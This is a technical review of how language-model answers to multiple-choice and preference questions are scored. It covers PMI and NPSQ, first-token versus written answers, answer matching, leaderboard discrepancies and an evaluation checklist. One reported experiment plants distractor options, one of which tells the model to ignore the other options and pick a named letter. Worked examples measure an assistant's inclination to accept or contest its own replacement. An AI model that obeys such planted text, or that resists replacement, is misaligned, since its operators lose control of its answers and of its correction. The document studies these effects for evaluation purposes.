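Cho et al. use the question-removed score to examine individual decisions. They split the winner's lead over the runner-up into the lead it already had without the question and the change the question made. If the first part is larger, they call the decision choice-sensitive. In the invented item, A beats B by 1 nat. Without the question, A was 1 nat behind, so the answer texts contributed −1 and the question +2, and the decision is not choice-sensitive.

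*Choices Speak Louder than Questions* found that about 50% to 60% of cloze decisions were choice-sensitive for Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on HellaSwag, the hard part of ARC and MMLU, compared with about 20% to 40% in the lettered and hybrid formats. Dividing by length did not reduce choice sensitivity and sometimes increased it. Larger models were generally less choice-sensitive in the cloze format, and instruction-tuned models were less choice-sensitive than their base versions in all but one comparison.

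A choice-sensitive decision can still be correct. On MMLU, with summed likelihoods, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was correct in 59% of its question-driven cloze decisions and 32% of its choice-sensitive ones. When the model answered by letter, the figures were 70% and 60%, which fits the idea that a list of options contains hints.

Their proposed score is the normalised probability shift by the question, or NPSQ. If $Q$ is the question, $C$ whatever the prompt contains about the options, and $x$ a candidate, then

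$$\text{NPSQ} = \frac{\log P(x \mid Q, C) - \log P(x \mid C)}{-\log P(x \mid C)} = 1 - \frac{\log P(x \mid Q, C)}{\log P(x \mid C)}.$$

The numerator is PMI, with any list of options kept in the neutral prompt. The denominator is the largest possible rise in the candidate's log-probability, which can't go above zero. A scores 5/9 = 0.56 and B scores 3/8 = 0.38, so A wins again. The division also solves the problem with "petitions for clemency", which scores only 6/25 = 0.24.

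To test the score, Cho et al. replaced one wrong answer in each question with an irrelevant text that exploits a particular rule. Against the sum, they planted "Hello, everyone." Against length normalisation, they continued the greeting into a longer, highly predictable welcome speech. For the lettered format, the planted text told the model to ignore the other options and named a letter as the best answer, and a similar text for the hybrid format claimed to be the best match for the question. These are results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

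| Planted option and test | Rule | Share choosing it | Change in accuracy (points) | Share choosing it under NPSQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting, HellaSwag | Sum | 93.19% | −54.23 | under 0.17% |
| Welcome speech, ARC | Length-normalised | 41.30% | −18.17 | under 0.17% |
| Instruction, MMLU | Letter | 27.47% | −11.53 | 10.13% |
| Claim to be best, MMLU | Sum | 24.69% | −8.60 | 5.72% |
| Claim to be best, MMLU | Length-normalised | 38.84% | −17.17 | 5.72% |

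The greeting result is a striking failure of the sum, since no person would pick that ending. NPSQ does well here almost by design, because an unrelated question doesn't make the greeting more likely. Plain PMI should do well for the same reason, but Cho et al. did not test it, so the results don't show that the extra division is necessary. NPSQ was also less stable when the prompt included the options, and Mistral's accuracy under it dropped notably with the last two kinds of planted text.

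Another weakness appears when one option is very probable even without the question. Suppose a model gives label A a probability of 0.9 without the question and 0.6 with it, while B rises from 0.1 to 0.4. NPSQ is −3.85 for A and +0.60 for B, so it selects B, as does PMI, even though the model would still answer A more often. Both rules measure how much the question changes each option's probability, so they may not select the option that is most probable when the question is included.

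### Knowledge tests and preference tests

For a knowledge test, PMI suits a base model in the cloze format, particularly when the model's accuracy with the question removed is at or below chance. If that accuracy is well above chance, Kumar's partial subtraction is safer. Checking against the answer key can reveal a bad neutral prompt or an excessive correction, as it did on PIQA. But the experimenter should choose the rule on separate questions, because trying several on the test itself and keeping the best would inflate the result. An instruction-tuned model that answers well by letter needs no correction for wording, but it should still be tested with the answers in several orders.

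A preference test shouldn't use PMI or NPSQ to name the favoured answer, because a stable preference can be part of the prior. Suppose an assistant tends to accept its operators' decisions whatever they concern. Counting all wordings, the probability of acceptance is 0.60 after a neutral prompt and 0.66 after the question about replacement, while the probability of asking for reconsideration rises from 0.02 to 0.04. PMI is +0.10 for acceptance and +0.69 for reconsideration, so using PMI would name reconsideration as the favoured answer, although the assistant is more than 16 times as likely to accept. This mistake would be hard to notice because a preference test has no answer key.

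For such a test, it is better to write several equally natural wordings of each answer, match them for length, and compare their uncorrected likelihoods. The results should also include each wording's score with the question removed, to show which wordings were common to begin with.

Subtracting a baseline is useful when a preference test keeps the answer texts fixed and changes the situation, as EWoK does. The best baseline is then a matched question instead of a bare "Answer:", such as one in which the operators announce that they will replace a printer. In the invented item, acceptance scores 1 nat higher than reconsideration when the assistant itself faces replacement. If acceptance scored 3 nats higher for the printer, then making the assistant the thing replaced would have shifted the scores 2 nats toward reconsideration, though acceptance would still be more likely in both cases.

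## The case for reading the answer the model writes

Every rule so far scores text that the experimenter fixed in advance. The alternative is to let the model write an answer and then work out from the text which candidate it chose. Advocates of this method argue that users see only the reply, so if a token score favors a different answer, it doesn't measure the answer users receive.

### How a reply can differ from its first token

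An instruction-tuned model may open its answer to a lettered question with "Sure" or with the start of a refusal. Suppose the question about an AI assistant facing replacement lists acceptance as A and reconsideration as B, and the reply can open in four ways:

| First token | Probability | Share of these replies that choose A | Share that choose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.90 | 20% | 80% |
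| "I" (the start of a refusal) | 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| "A" | 0.03 | 100% | 0% |
| "B" | 0.02 | 0% | 100% |

Comparing the labels at the first token gives A, which holds 60% of the probability that the two labels share. The probability that the whole reply chooses B is a sum over all the openings $o$:

$$P(\text{reply chooses B} \mid q) = \sum_o P(o \mid q)\,P(\text{reply chooses B} \mid q, o).$$

This gives 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.02 = 0.74 for B and 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.21 for A. The label score is accurate for the 5% of replies that open with a label, but most replies open with "Sure", and 80% of those choose B.

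A first token that matches a label can also mislead. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is only an article. The option mass would still be high. The paper's remedy is prefilling, in which the experimenter writes the beginning of the model's reply so that a label is the natural next token.

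The opening of an instruction-tuned model's reply may have little to do with the content of its answer. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), researchers forced models to begin their solutions to maths problems with less probable first tokens. The instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B gave its most probable first token a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most probable about 0.0000003, yet it solved nearly the same number of problems with either. The base version spread its probability more widely, and its accuracy fell from 70.01% with the most probable token to 55.30% with the twentieth.

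### Mismatch rates in two 2024 studies

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often first tokens and replies disagree. They tested six chat models: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral 8x7B. The models answered 414 questions about public issues from OpinionQA, which draws on Pew Research Center surveys, with the options in ten different orders. For each question, the researchers checked whether the label with the highest first-token probability matched the option chosen in the written reply. They identified the chosen option with a classifier they had trained, which was 99% accurate on test examples that people had labelled.

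The two choices differed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% of the time for the largest. Refusals caused many of the mismatches, but a considerable number had other causes. The smallest model refused 51.4% of the time. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six but did not eliminate it.

For five models, the first-token choice disagreed with the written answer more often when the prompt showed the answer format with a dummy question and "Answer: C" than when it told the model to start with a letter. With the dummy question, the largest Llama 2's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the instruction. Its written answers were spread more evenly.

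The same researchers also ran the comparison on MMLU:

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy of first-token choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Comparing accuracies understates how often the two methods disagree. Mixtral's two sets of choices differ on 9.0% of the questions, but their accuracies are only 0.4 points apart, because the questions that only one method gets right almost balance those that only the other gets right. The differences don't cancel out for an experimenter who cares about individual choices, as in a preference test.

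A second paper, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, asked which measure is more stable when the wording changes. The researchers introduced typos, swapped words and reordered the options of MMLU questions, and calculated the entropy of the resulting answers. Entropy is 0 bits if the model always gives the same answer and 1 bit if it divides its answers equally between two options. Reordering the options had the largest effect:

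| Model | Mismatch | Entropy of first-token choices | Entropy of written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

For the two models with a mismatch above 50%, the written answers also showed less label bias than first-token choices corrected with PriDe. Gemma often began its reply with "Answer:", so the researchers tried reading its third token instead. This made the score slightly more stable, but not as stable as the written answers.

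Mistral usually did begin its answer with a letter, and its label scores were as stable as its text. The other models' label scores therefore seem to have been unstable largely because they were read at a position where the model was about to write something else, so these results do not show that probabilities are unreliable in general.

Both studies tested only scores taken from the start of the reply. *My Answer is C* also expresses doubt about using the probability of whole candidate answers, but leaves testing it to later work. In principle, the same objection applies to whole-answer likelihood. In the cloze version of the invented item, the two candidates together account for only 2.5% of replies, and their ranking doesn't determine what the other 97.5% say.

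### Newer models

Recent models follow instructions better, but a prompt may contain more than one instruction. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt that contained a short note and a complete multiple-choice question. The task was to forecast how many out of 100 readers who had seen only the note would answer the question correctly. The permitted forecasts were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, but the quoted question ended with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D.

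The Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters usually followed both instructions, writing a letter and then a forecast. A rule that compared the five numbers at the first token still produced a forecast, even though the median total probability of those numbers at that token was about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, depending on the model. When the researchers deleted the instruction inside the quoted question, the models stopped opening with a letter.

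Guo and colleagues compared the forecasts with a reader model's actual results on 240 passages. They used the AUC, the probability that a correctly answered question received a higher forecast than an incorrectly answered one. The first-token forecasts had an average AUC of 0.493, where chance is 0.5. Prefilling the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the average to 0.615. The prefill also raised the median option mass above one half for all nine models tested this way. The improved forecasts were still poor as probabilities, with a larger squared error than a constant forecast of 50%.

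A score can still be useful when option mass is low. Guo and colleagues also examined a program that estimates a model's confidence by asking whether its own answer is true. On 500 trivia questions, "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 0.00000005 in the three Qwen3 models. Yet the share of that probability on "True" separated correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.860. Guo and colleagues could check this only because trivia questions have known answers, so low option mass still leaves the results of a preference test in doubt, where there are no known answers to check against.

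Prefilling doesn't always fix the problem either. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) studies how models choose a number and computes the total probability of all valid replies. With 30 numbers to choose from, this total ranged from 0.211 to almost 1 in the instruction-tuned cases kept for the main comparisons. For Mistral-7B-Instruct with a prefilled opening, it was below 0.0001.

### Scoring before and after reasoning

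Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives the experimenter two places to read a label's probability. A reading before the reasoning describes what the model would answer if it had to choose at once. A reading afterwards describes the conclusion of one particular piece of reasoning $r$. The overall probability of answer $a$ after reasoning is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

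$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, r).$$

Suppose the probability of acceptance is 0.55 when the model must answer immediately. When it reasons first, it leans towards acceptance in 30% of its reasoning texts, and the probability of acceptance is then 0.98. In the other 70% it leans towards reconsideration, and the probability is 0.03. The average probability of acceptance after reasoning is 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.315, but a single reading would give 0.98 or 0.03, neither of which is close to it. The score depends on a random draw of the reasoning, however exact it looks, so the experimenter has to sample the reasoning many times.

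In *Think Again!*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) tested how reasoning changes the opinions language models express. Ten models answered questions on 20 subjects, including immigration, free speech and AI regulation, with five runs per question. They answered directly, after reasoning, and after reviewing their reasoning. The researchers read the written answer in all three cases, so differences between the cases don't come from the scoring rule.

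| Model | Distance from neutral, direct | Distance from neutral, after reasoning | Reliability, direct | Reliability, after reasoning | Reliability, after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The distance from neutral ranges from 0 to 1, and reliability is 1 if the model gives the same answer in all five runs. Reasoning made GPT-4o and Qwen less neutral and Llama more neutral, and it lowered reliability for nine of the ten models. Refusals count as neutral in the distance measure, so GPT-4o's move away from neutral could reflect fewer refusals as well as stronger opinions.

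These results give no reason to regard the direct answer or the reasoned one as the model's real opinion. An experimenter who wants to predict what users will read should test the model in the mode those users will use.

### Errors in reading the text

A written answer has to become a choice before anyone can count it. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, compared several ways of doing this with human readings of 1,000 replies. The replies came from eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, answering questions from a corrected subset of MMLU. The table shows agreement as Cohen's kappa times 100, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

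| Method | Free reply | Reasoning first | Required format | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token label probabilities | 74.7 | not applicable | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Search for fixed text patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Extraction model (xFinder-Llama) | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Agreement between human readers | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

A required format such as "Answer: C" makes every method more reliable, including label probabilities, but it can lower the model's performance. When the extraction model read the answers, accuracy on science and mathematics questions was 47.2% when models reasoned first and 43.6% with the required format. In the humanities it was 55.0% either way. Pattern searches found no answer in 8.2% of replies with reasoning, compared with 0.6% in the required format. A test that counts these replies as wrong underestimates the model.

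Extraction models make a different mistake when they find an answer in a reply that has no valid one. In one reply, the tested model's reasoning placed most Venus figurines in Europe, but its last line was "Answer: B. Africa". Human readers marked such replies as having no valid answer. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 similar replies, and xFinder-Llama detected the contradiction in only 1.9% of them. In another 1,000 replies that each supported several answers, it detected the problem in 10.9%.

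When given ambiguous replies, the extraction model xFinder-Llama often picked a label anyway, and on two tests up to 89.9% of its picks were the correct answer. It appears to have answered some of the questions itself. On a knowledge test this inflates the tested model's accuracy, and on a preference test it could add the extraction model's own preferences to the results.

Refusals need their own category. The smallest Llama 2 model refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section, but first-token scoring still recorded a choice for each one. Counting a refusal as a wrong answer may be fair on a knowledge test, but on a preference test the refusal rate is itself a result. If the experimenter drops the refusals, the remaining choices cover only the questions the model answered.

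If no option can be extracted from a reply, a person or a second model has to interpret it, and models can judge differently from people. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had people and three language models rate open-ended replies for traits such as verbosity. The human and language-model ratings, averaged for each model rated, correlated at 0.51. Verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87 for the language models but only 0.44 for the people. Experimenters who use a model to interpret replies should therefore compare a sample of its readings with human ones.

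### Removing the options

Even when the model's written answer is scored, the options are still in the prompt and may help the model. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B to pick correct answers from the options without seeing the question. It reached 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%, and 83% on a revised version of TruthfulQA with two options per question. These figures show how much information the options contain, but a model that also sees the question may not rely on it.

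Their alternative, answer matching, removes the options in three steps:

1. The tested model receives only the question and writes its own answer.
2. A second model receives the question, this answer and the correct answer.
3. The second model decides whether the two answers mean the same thing.

The second model doesn't need to solve the question. In the main comparison, Qwen2.5-7B answered hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The researchers measured each grading method's agreement with that program by Scott's π, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance:

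| Grading method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek v3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 as judge, without the correct answer | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze likelihood | 0.07 |

In 85% of the errors in ordinary multiple choice, the model got the question right with the options but wrong without them. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, modern matching models agreed with human graders almost as closely as two human graders agreed with each other. Removing the options lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by more than 20% and changed the ranking of models on both tests. Removing them didn't raise costs, because models wrote longer replies when they saw options.

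The low figure for cloze likelihood doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring rule, because the written answers could include reasoning, whereas the likelihood score was used to rank the final answers immediately after the question. Chandak and colleagues suggest this difference as a possible explanation for the low figure. The experiment also uses the correctness of the written answer as its standard of comparison, which makes sense only if free writing is the ability of interest. That assumption is reasonable for a chat assistant, but it means the low figure can't settle what a test ought to measure.

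Answer matching requires questions that have one correct answer and can be answered without seeing the options. Fewer than half of the multiple-choice questions met this condition. The researchers also didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher by giving vague replies or several answers at once.

A preference question has no correct answer to match, so the second model could instead compare each free reply with descriptions of acceptance and reconsideration, and mark it as one, the other, both or neither. This would count requests for reconsideration regardless of their wording.

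### Which models return log-probabilities

With many commercial models, the experimenter can only read the text the model writes. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning about fables, reports that OpenAI's interface gave log-probabilities for GPT-4o's 20 most likely next tokens. The interfaces for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 gave none. The 20 most likely tokens usually include the answer labels, but whole-answer scoring needs the probability of every token in a fixed answer, including any outside the top 20.

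In March 2026, Contreras obtained log-probabilities for 7 of 25 models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek V3.2, DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. None of the Claude or Gemini models returned them, nor did GPT-5.4 Mini. Access depends partly on the hosting service. Contreras got none for Gemma 3 27B, for example, but Google publishes its weights, so anyone who runs the model directly can read every logit.

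A comparison between open and closed models may therefore mix two methods. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* lists Qwen3-Coder 30B at 89.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 90.9% in the same table. Qwen's score comes from length-normalised likelihood, while Claude's comes from written answers, with any reply in the wrong format counted as an error. The 1.5-point gap is too small to attribute to the models when the scoring rules differ.

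### What written answers can miss

Defenders of likelihood reply that a written answer shows which option won but not by how much. If the experimenter always takes the most probable token, a model writes the same answer whether it gives acceptance a probability of 51% or 99%. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, for example, Guo and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B wrote 70 as its forecast for 232 of the 240 passages. Averaged over four models, the written forecasts had an AUC 0.077 lower than forecasts computed from the probabilities of all five numbers after the prefilled phrase.

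Random sampling can recover the missing information, but slowly. If the true probability of an answer is $p$, the standard error of its frequency in $n$ replies is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If an answer has a probability of 0.55, an estimate from 100 replies has a standard error of about 0.05, as large as the answer's lead over an even split. The experimenter needs about 400 replies to make the lead twice the standard error. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand would not appear in 100 replies about 90% of the time. When the answer is a single label at a known position, one run of the model gives the exact probability of each answer.

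A single sampled reply is random, so some mismatch with a probability score is unavoidable. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), which examines tests of whether models misgender people, relates the minimum rate of mismatch to how much more probable one next token is than the others. The 2024 studies avoided this randomness in their main comparisons by always taking the most probable token.

With enough samples and a strict format, scores from written answers can agree almost perfectly with scores from log-probabilities. Contreras asked each model to reply with only a number, usually from 1 to 5, and averaged 30 replies to each statement. For the seven models with available log-probabilities, these averages correlated at 0.999 with the scores computed from the probabilities of the numbers. An experimenter without access to log-probabilities can thus get nearly the same result by averaging repeated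 runs. The correlation does not measure whether the answers predict the model's later actions.

Reading the model's written answer works worst for base models. Even *Look at the Text* accepts that scoring probabilities was appropriate for models such as GPT-3, because they followed instructions poorly and their completions were therefore hard to interpret.

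## How much the scoring rule changes results, and how to check

The choice of scoring rule has changed published scores and even the order of models in public rankings. In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that the LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in the paper that introduced them. Hugging Face investigated and found three programs in use for the same test, each with its own way of scoring:

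- The original MMLU program compares the probabilities of the four answer letters.
- HELM, a program from Stanford University, has the model write an answer and gives a point only for the correct letter.
- The LM Evaluation Harness, in its version of January 2023, compared the probabilities of each letter together with the full answer text.

These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
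|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA 65B scores 7.8 points higher than Falcon 40B under the original program but 3.9 points lower under the Harness. The stronger models lose accuracy when scoring includes the answer text. The weakest models rise from near chance to about a third of answers correct, probably because they can't reliably connect a letter with an answer.

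The programs differ in more than their scoring rules. HELM's rule is stricter than the original one because it requires the correct letter to be the most probable token overall, not just the most probable of the four letters. With identical prompts, HELM could therefore never give the higher score, yet it did for five of the eight models tested. Small differences in the prompts, such as whether "Question:" comes first, are a likely reason. Contributors to the Harness later changed its scoring to match the original program.

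Gu and colleagues found a similar spread in published scores for the hard part of ARC. Reported scores for Llama 2 13B ranged from 48.8% to 67.6%. Hugging Face's leaderboard used the cloze format with 25 solved examples in the prompt. Llama 2 13B scored 59.4% there and the newer Llama 3 8B scored 60.2%, a gap of 0.8 points. The Llama 3 developers also used 25 examples, but with the lettered format, and reported 67.6% and 78.6%, a gap of 11 points.

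Gu and colleagues propose, as a standard, running each test in both formats and reporting the better result. This makes sense for testing what a model knows, but it doesn't work for a preference test, which has no answer key to show which result is better.

### Different methods on the same items

Published scores often differ in several ways at once, so an experiment that varies the method on fixed items is more informative. In *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues used an existing experiment on irony, metaphor, humour and four other aspects of language in context. Each of the seven groups had 20 to 40 items with two, four or five possible answers. The researchers tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, text-davinci-002, LLaMA-2 7B and FLAN-T5-XL with five methods:

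1. The model wrote an answer, and the researchers judged by hand whether it matched the correct option.
2. They scored the text of each option by its probability, with several corrections for length and for the answer prior.
3. They scored the options' labels.
4. The model rated each option from 1 to 5, and they averaged the ratings, weighted by their probabilities.
5. They compared numerical representations of the prompt and each option, and chose the most similar option.

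Labels gave the best overall results for three of the models. For GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, written answers and scoring the option texts both did slightly better than labels. For text-davinci-002, the best method varied between groups of items. Some of these differences may be noise, since an accuracy of 70% on 30 items has a standard error of about 8 points. The choice of method seemed to matter more for the weaker models. Tsvilodub and colleagues warn that being free to choose a method lets researchers overstate results without meaning to, and suggest registering the analysis in advance.

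A faulty rule doesn't always spoil a comparison between two models or conditions. Abbas and colleagues give a formula that shows when it does. Let $\pi$ be the true share of items on which a model favours answer X over answer Y. Let $s$ be the probability that the rule records X when X is right, and $c$ the probability that it records Y when Y is right. The measured share is

$$m = s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi).$$

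If $s$ and $c$ are the same in both conditions, the measured difference is

$$m_2 - m_1 = (s + c - 1)(\pi_2 - \pi_1).$$

For any rule better than chance, the factor $s + c - 1$ lies between 0 and 1, so the error can shrink a difference but cannot reverse it. With $s = 0.8$ and $c = 0.7$, a true rise from 40% to 60% appears as a rise from 50% to 60%.

An error that changes between conditions can distort the comparison much more. If the true share stays at 40% but $c$ falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the measured share rises from 50% to 62%.

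Compression to 4 bits changed how often each of the eight models in the study chose the first option in a list. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the loss of 13.6 points under letter scoring shrank to 7.3 when Abbas and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options. The gain of 9.8 points under token averages shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.8 under the plain sum.

### Two setups that reverse a ranking

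The most systematic comparison comes from the University of Oslo, where Qian and colleagues studied a decision that developers face early in training. To choose a body of training text, developers train a small model on each candidate text and keep the text whose model scores best. The researchers used 26 models with 2 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. The models differed only in their training text. The study covered 80 tasks and eight design choices, which the table lists together with two of the possible setups:

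| Design choice | Options | Setup A | Setup B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples | none, five | five | five |
| Prompt wordings | one, mean of several, best of several | best | best |
| Rescaling of task scores | none, relative to chance, by standard deviation, by range | relative to chance | by standard deviation |
| Averaging | over tasks, over categories of task | categories | tasks |
| Format | cloze, lettered, hybrid | cloze | lettered |
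| Correction of log-probabilities | none, per character, PMI | none | per character |
| Measure | accuracy, probability of the correct answer, its share among the candidates | accuracy | probability |
| Written output | most probable token, random sampling | not applicable | not applicable |

At the end of training, the two setups ranked the six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was −0.6. Assuming no ties, 12 of the 15 pairs were reversed. The model trained on MADLAD-400, a collection of web text, came first under setup A and last under setup B. Two models trained on machine-translated text moved from the bottom under setup A to the top under setup B. A developer would have chosen different training text depending on the setup.

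The reversal doesn't isolate the scoring rule's effect, because the two setups differ in five choices. Setup B also uses the lettered format, which the same study found least informative for models of this size. The example shows that two setups built from common options can contradict each other, but not how often they do.

To judge single choices, the researchers compared pairs of setups that differed in only one. They recorded how often each option did better on their three criteria: scores that rise during training, a clear distance from chance and consistent rankings. They repeated this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. These are some of the win rates, averaged over the three criteria:

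| Option | 2-billion-parameter models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze format | 76% | 61% |
| Lettered format | 20% | 38% |
| Probability of the correct answer | 93% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 6% | 37% |

The lettered format improved most in ranking consistency, where its win rate rose from 33% to 71%. On the Norwegian tasks, the hybrid format did best for the larger models. PMI's win rate for separating scores from chance was 66% among the small models and 17% among the larger ones. Giving five solved examples worked better than giving none at both model sizes, and using several prompt wordings worked better than using one.

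Qian and colleagues tested only three larger models, so they call the changes with model size suggestive. They could compare formats only in Finnish and Norwegian. Their three criteria are also indirect, and a setup could meet them all while measuring something narrow. None of this carries over easily to preference tests, because nobody knows whether a preference should grow stronger during training.

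### How format interacts with model size

Other studies support the shift towards lettered formats as models become more capable. Gu and colleagues tested OLMo-7B-0424 on MMLU throughout its training. Its letter scores stayed at chance until it had been trained on about 400 billion tokens, and then overtook its cloze scores. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with cloze.

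Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, went further and scored statements without the question. They had a model rewrite every option of 88,910 multiple-choice questions as a statement, such as "The capital of France is Paris." They then tested 95 models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters in two ways. One method chose the statement with the highest average log-probability per token, and the other asked the question and read the letter the model wrote.

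Accuracy on statements rose only slowly with model size. Written answers were often less accurate than statements in small models, but they improved sharply with size and were far more accurate in large models. Instruction-tuned models reached the point where written answers were more accurate at smaller sizes.

In an earlier trial with 51 models, the same researchers scored each option by likelihood after a prompt containing the question and the full list of options. Accuracy rose with model size about as fast as it did for written answers. The contrast therefore seems to depend more on whether the prompt includes the question and its options than on the use of likelihood. The best and second-best statements also usually had almost the same average probability, so the statement scores rest on small margins.

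No scoring rule is reliable for every model, so experimenters have to test their rule on the model and items they use. The ten checks below start with the formula because a mistake in it makes the later results meaningless.

### 1. Write out the formula and the token positions

A test report should state the exact text before the answer, including spaces; which tokens are scored; the row of logits that predicts each one; any ending token; the unit of length; and any neutral prompt. Izawa and colleagues, for example, print the formula for their score, which shows that it is the plain sum over every token of a candidate.

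A method's name doesn't fully specify how answers were scored. Prompts called "hybrid" may or may not contain letters, and *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) uses the term in a way that also includes length normalisation, which the Oslo study treats as a separate choice.

If tests have different numbers of candidates, the formula should also account for guessing. One of the Oslo study's rescalings subtracts the chance level from the accuracy and divides the result by 1 minus the chance level. An accuracy of 60% becomes 0.20 with two candidates and 0.40 with three.

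The check fails if a second person with the same model can't recompute the score of a sample item from the description.

### 2. Add a constant to the logits

Adding a constant to every logit in a row doesn't change the model's predictions, so it must not change the score either. To check this, the experimenter can save the logits for a few items, add a different constant to each row and recompute the scores. Using the same constant for every row is a weaker test, because it would raise the teacher-forced mean logit of both answers equally and the same answer would still win.

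The check fails if any score changes by more than a rounding error. The calculation should use 32-bit numbers, because 16-bit numbers near 100 are 0.0625 apart, which would hide smaller differences.

Another test of the software is to run the items again in a different order. Abbas and colleagues found that rearranging the groups of items that a computer processes together changed 0.8% to 6.4% of choices under a common method of 8-bit compression. Padding single items to a common length changed 2.2% to 5.6%. At 16 bits, neither change affected more than 0.6% of choices. A reported effect no larger than the differences between such runs could come from the software.

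### 3. Give the answers the same form and length

The answers should have the same grammatical form, the same number of tokens under the tested model's tokenizer and, as nearly as possible, the same number of characters. Even a one-letter difference can change the results. Gu and colleagues noticed that dividing each answer's score by its number of characters slightly improved some models' accuracy on a yes-or-no test, only because "yes" is longer than "no".

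Suppose "yes" has a log-probability of −0.8 and "no" has −0.7. "No" is more probable, but dividing each log-probability by the answer's length in characters, including the leading space, gives −0.20 for "yes" (4 characters) and −0.23 for "no" (3 characters), so "yes" scores higher.

When the answers can't be equal in length, each attitude should have the shorter answer in half of the items. The check fails if one attitude's answers are usually shorter, or if the higher-scoring attitude depends on which answer is shorter.

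### 4. Swap the order and the labels

Lettered and hybrid tests should present every item with its answers in each order, and should also vary the letters independently of the positions. Models can be extremely biased towards some labels and positions. In the released version of HaluEval, which has two answers per item, the correct answer always comes first. Abbas and colleagues report that SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, scored 97.5% in that order and 0.5% with the answers reversed, so either score alone would have been misleading about the model's knowledge.

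The check fails if attitude X scores higher on most items in one order and attitude Y scores higher on most items in the other. Averaging over orders gives a fairer estimate in that case, but the report should also include the result for each order and the share of items on which the choice stayed the same. In that study, reversing the options left the answer unchanged in only 45% of cases on average across the eight uncompressed models.

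### 5. Report the option mass

The experimenter adds the probabilities of all accepted spellings of every label, then reports the median and lowest totals across the items. One half is a reasonable lower limit, because below it the model is more likely than not to begin its reply with something that isn't a label.

Tests that score full answer texts need a different standard, because other wordings of the same answers take much of the probability. Such a test fails the check if the probability outside the list exceeds the winner's lead and the experimenter has no other evidence about what the remaining replies say. That evidence can come from rewording and from reading written answers.

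### 6. Score the answers without the question

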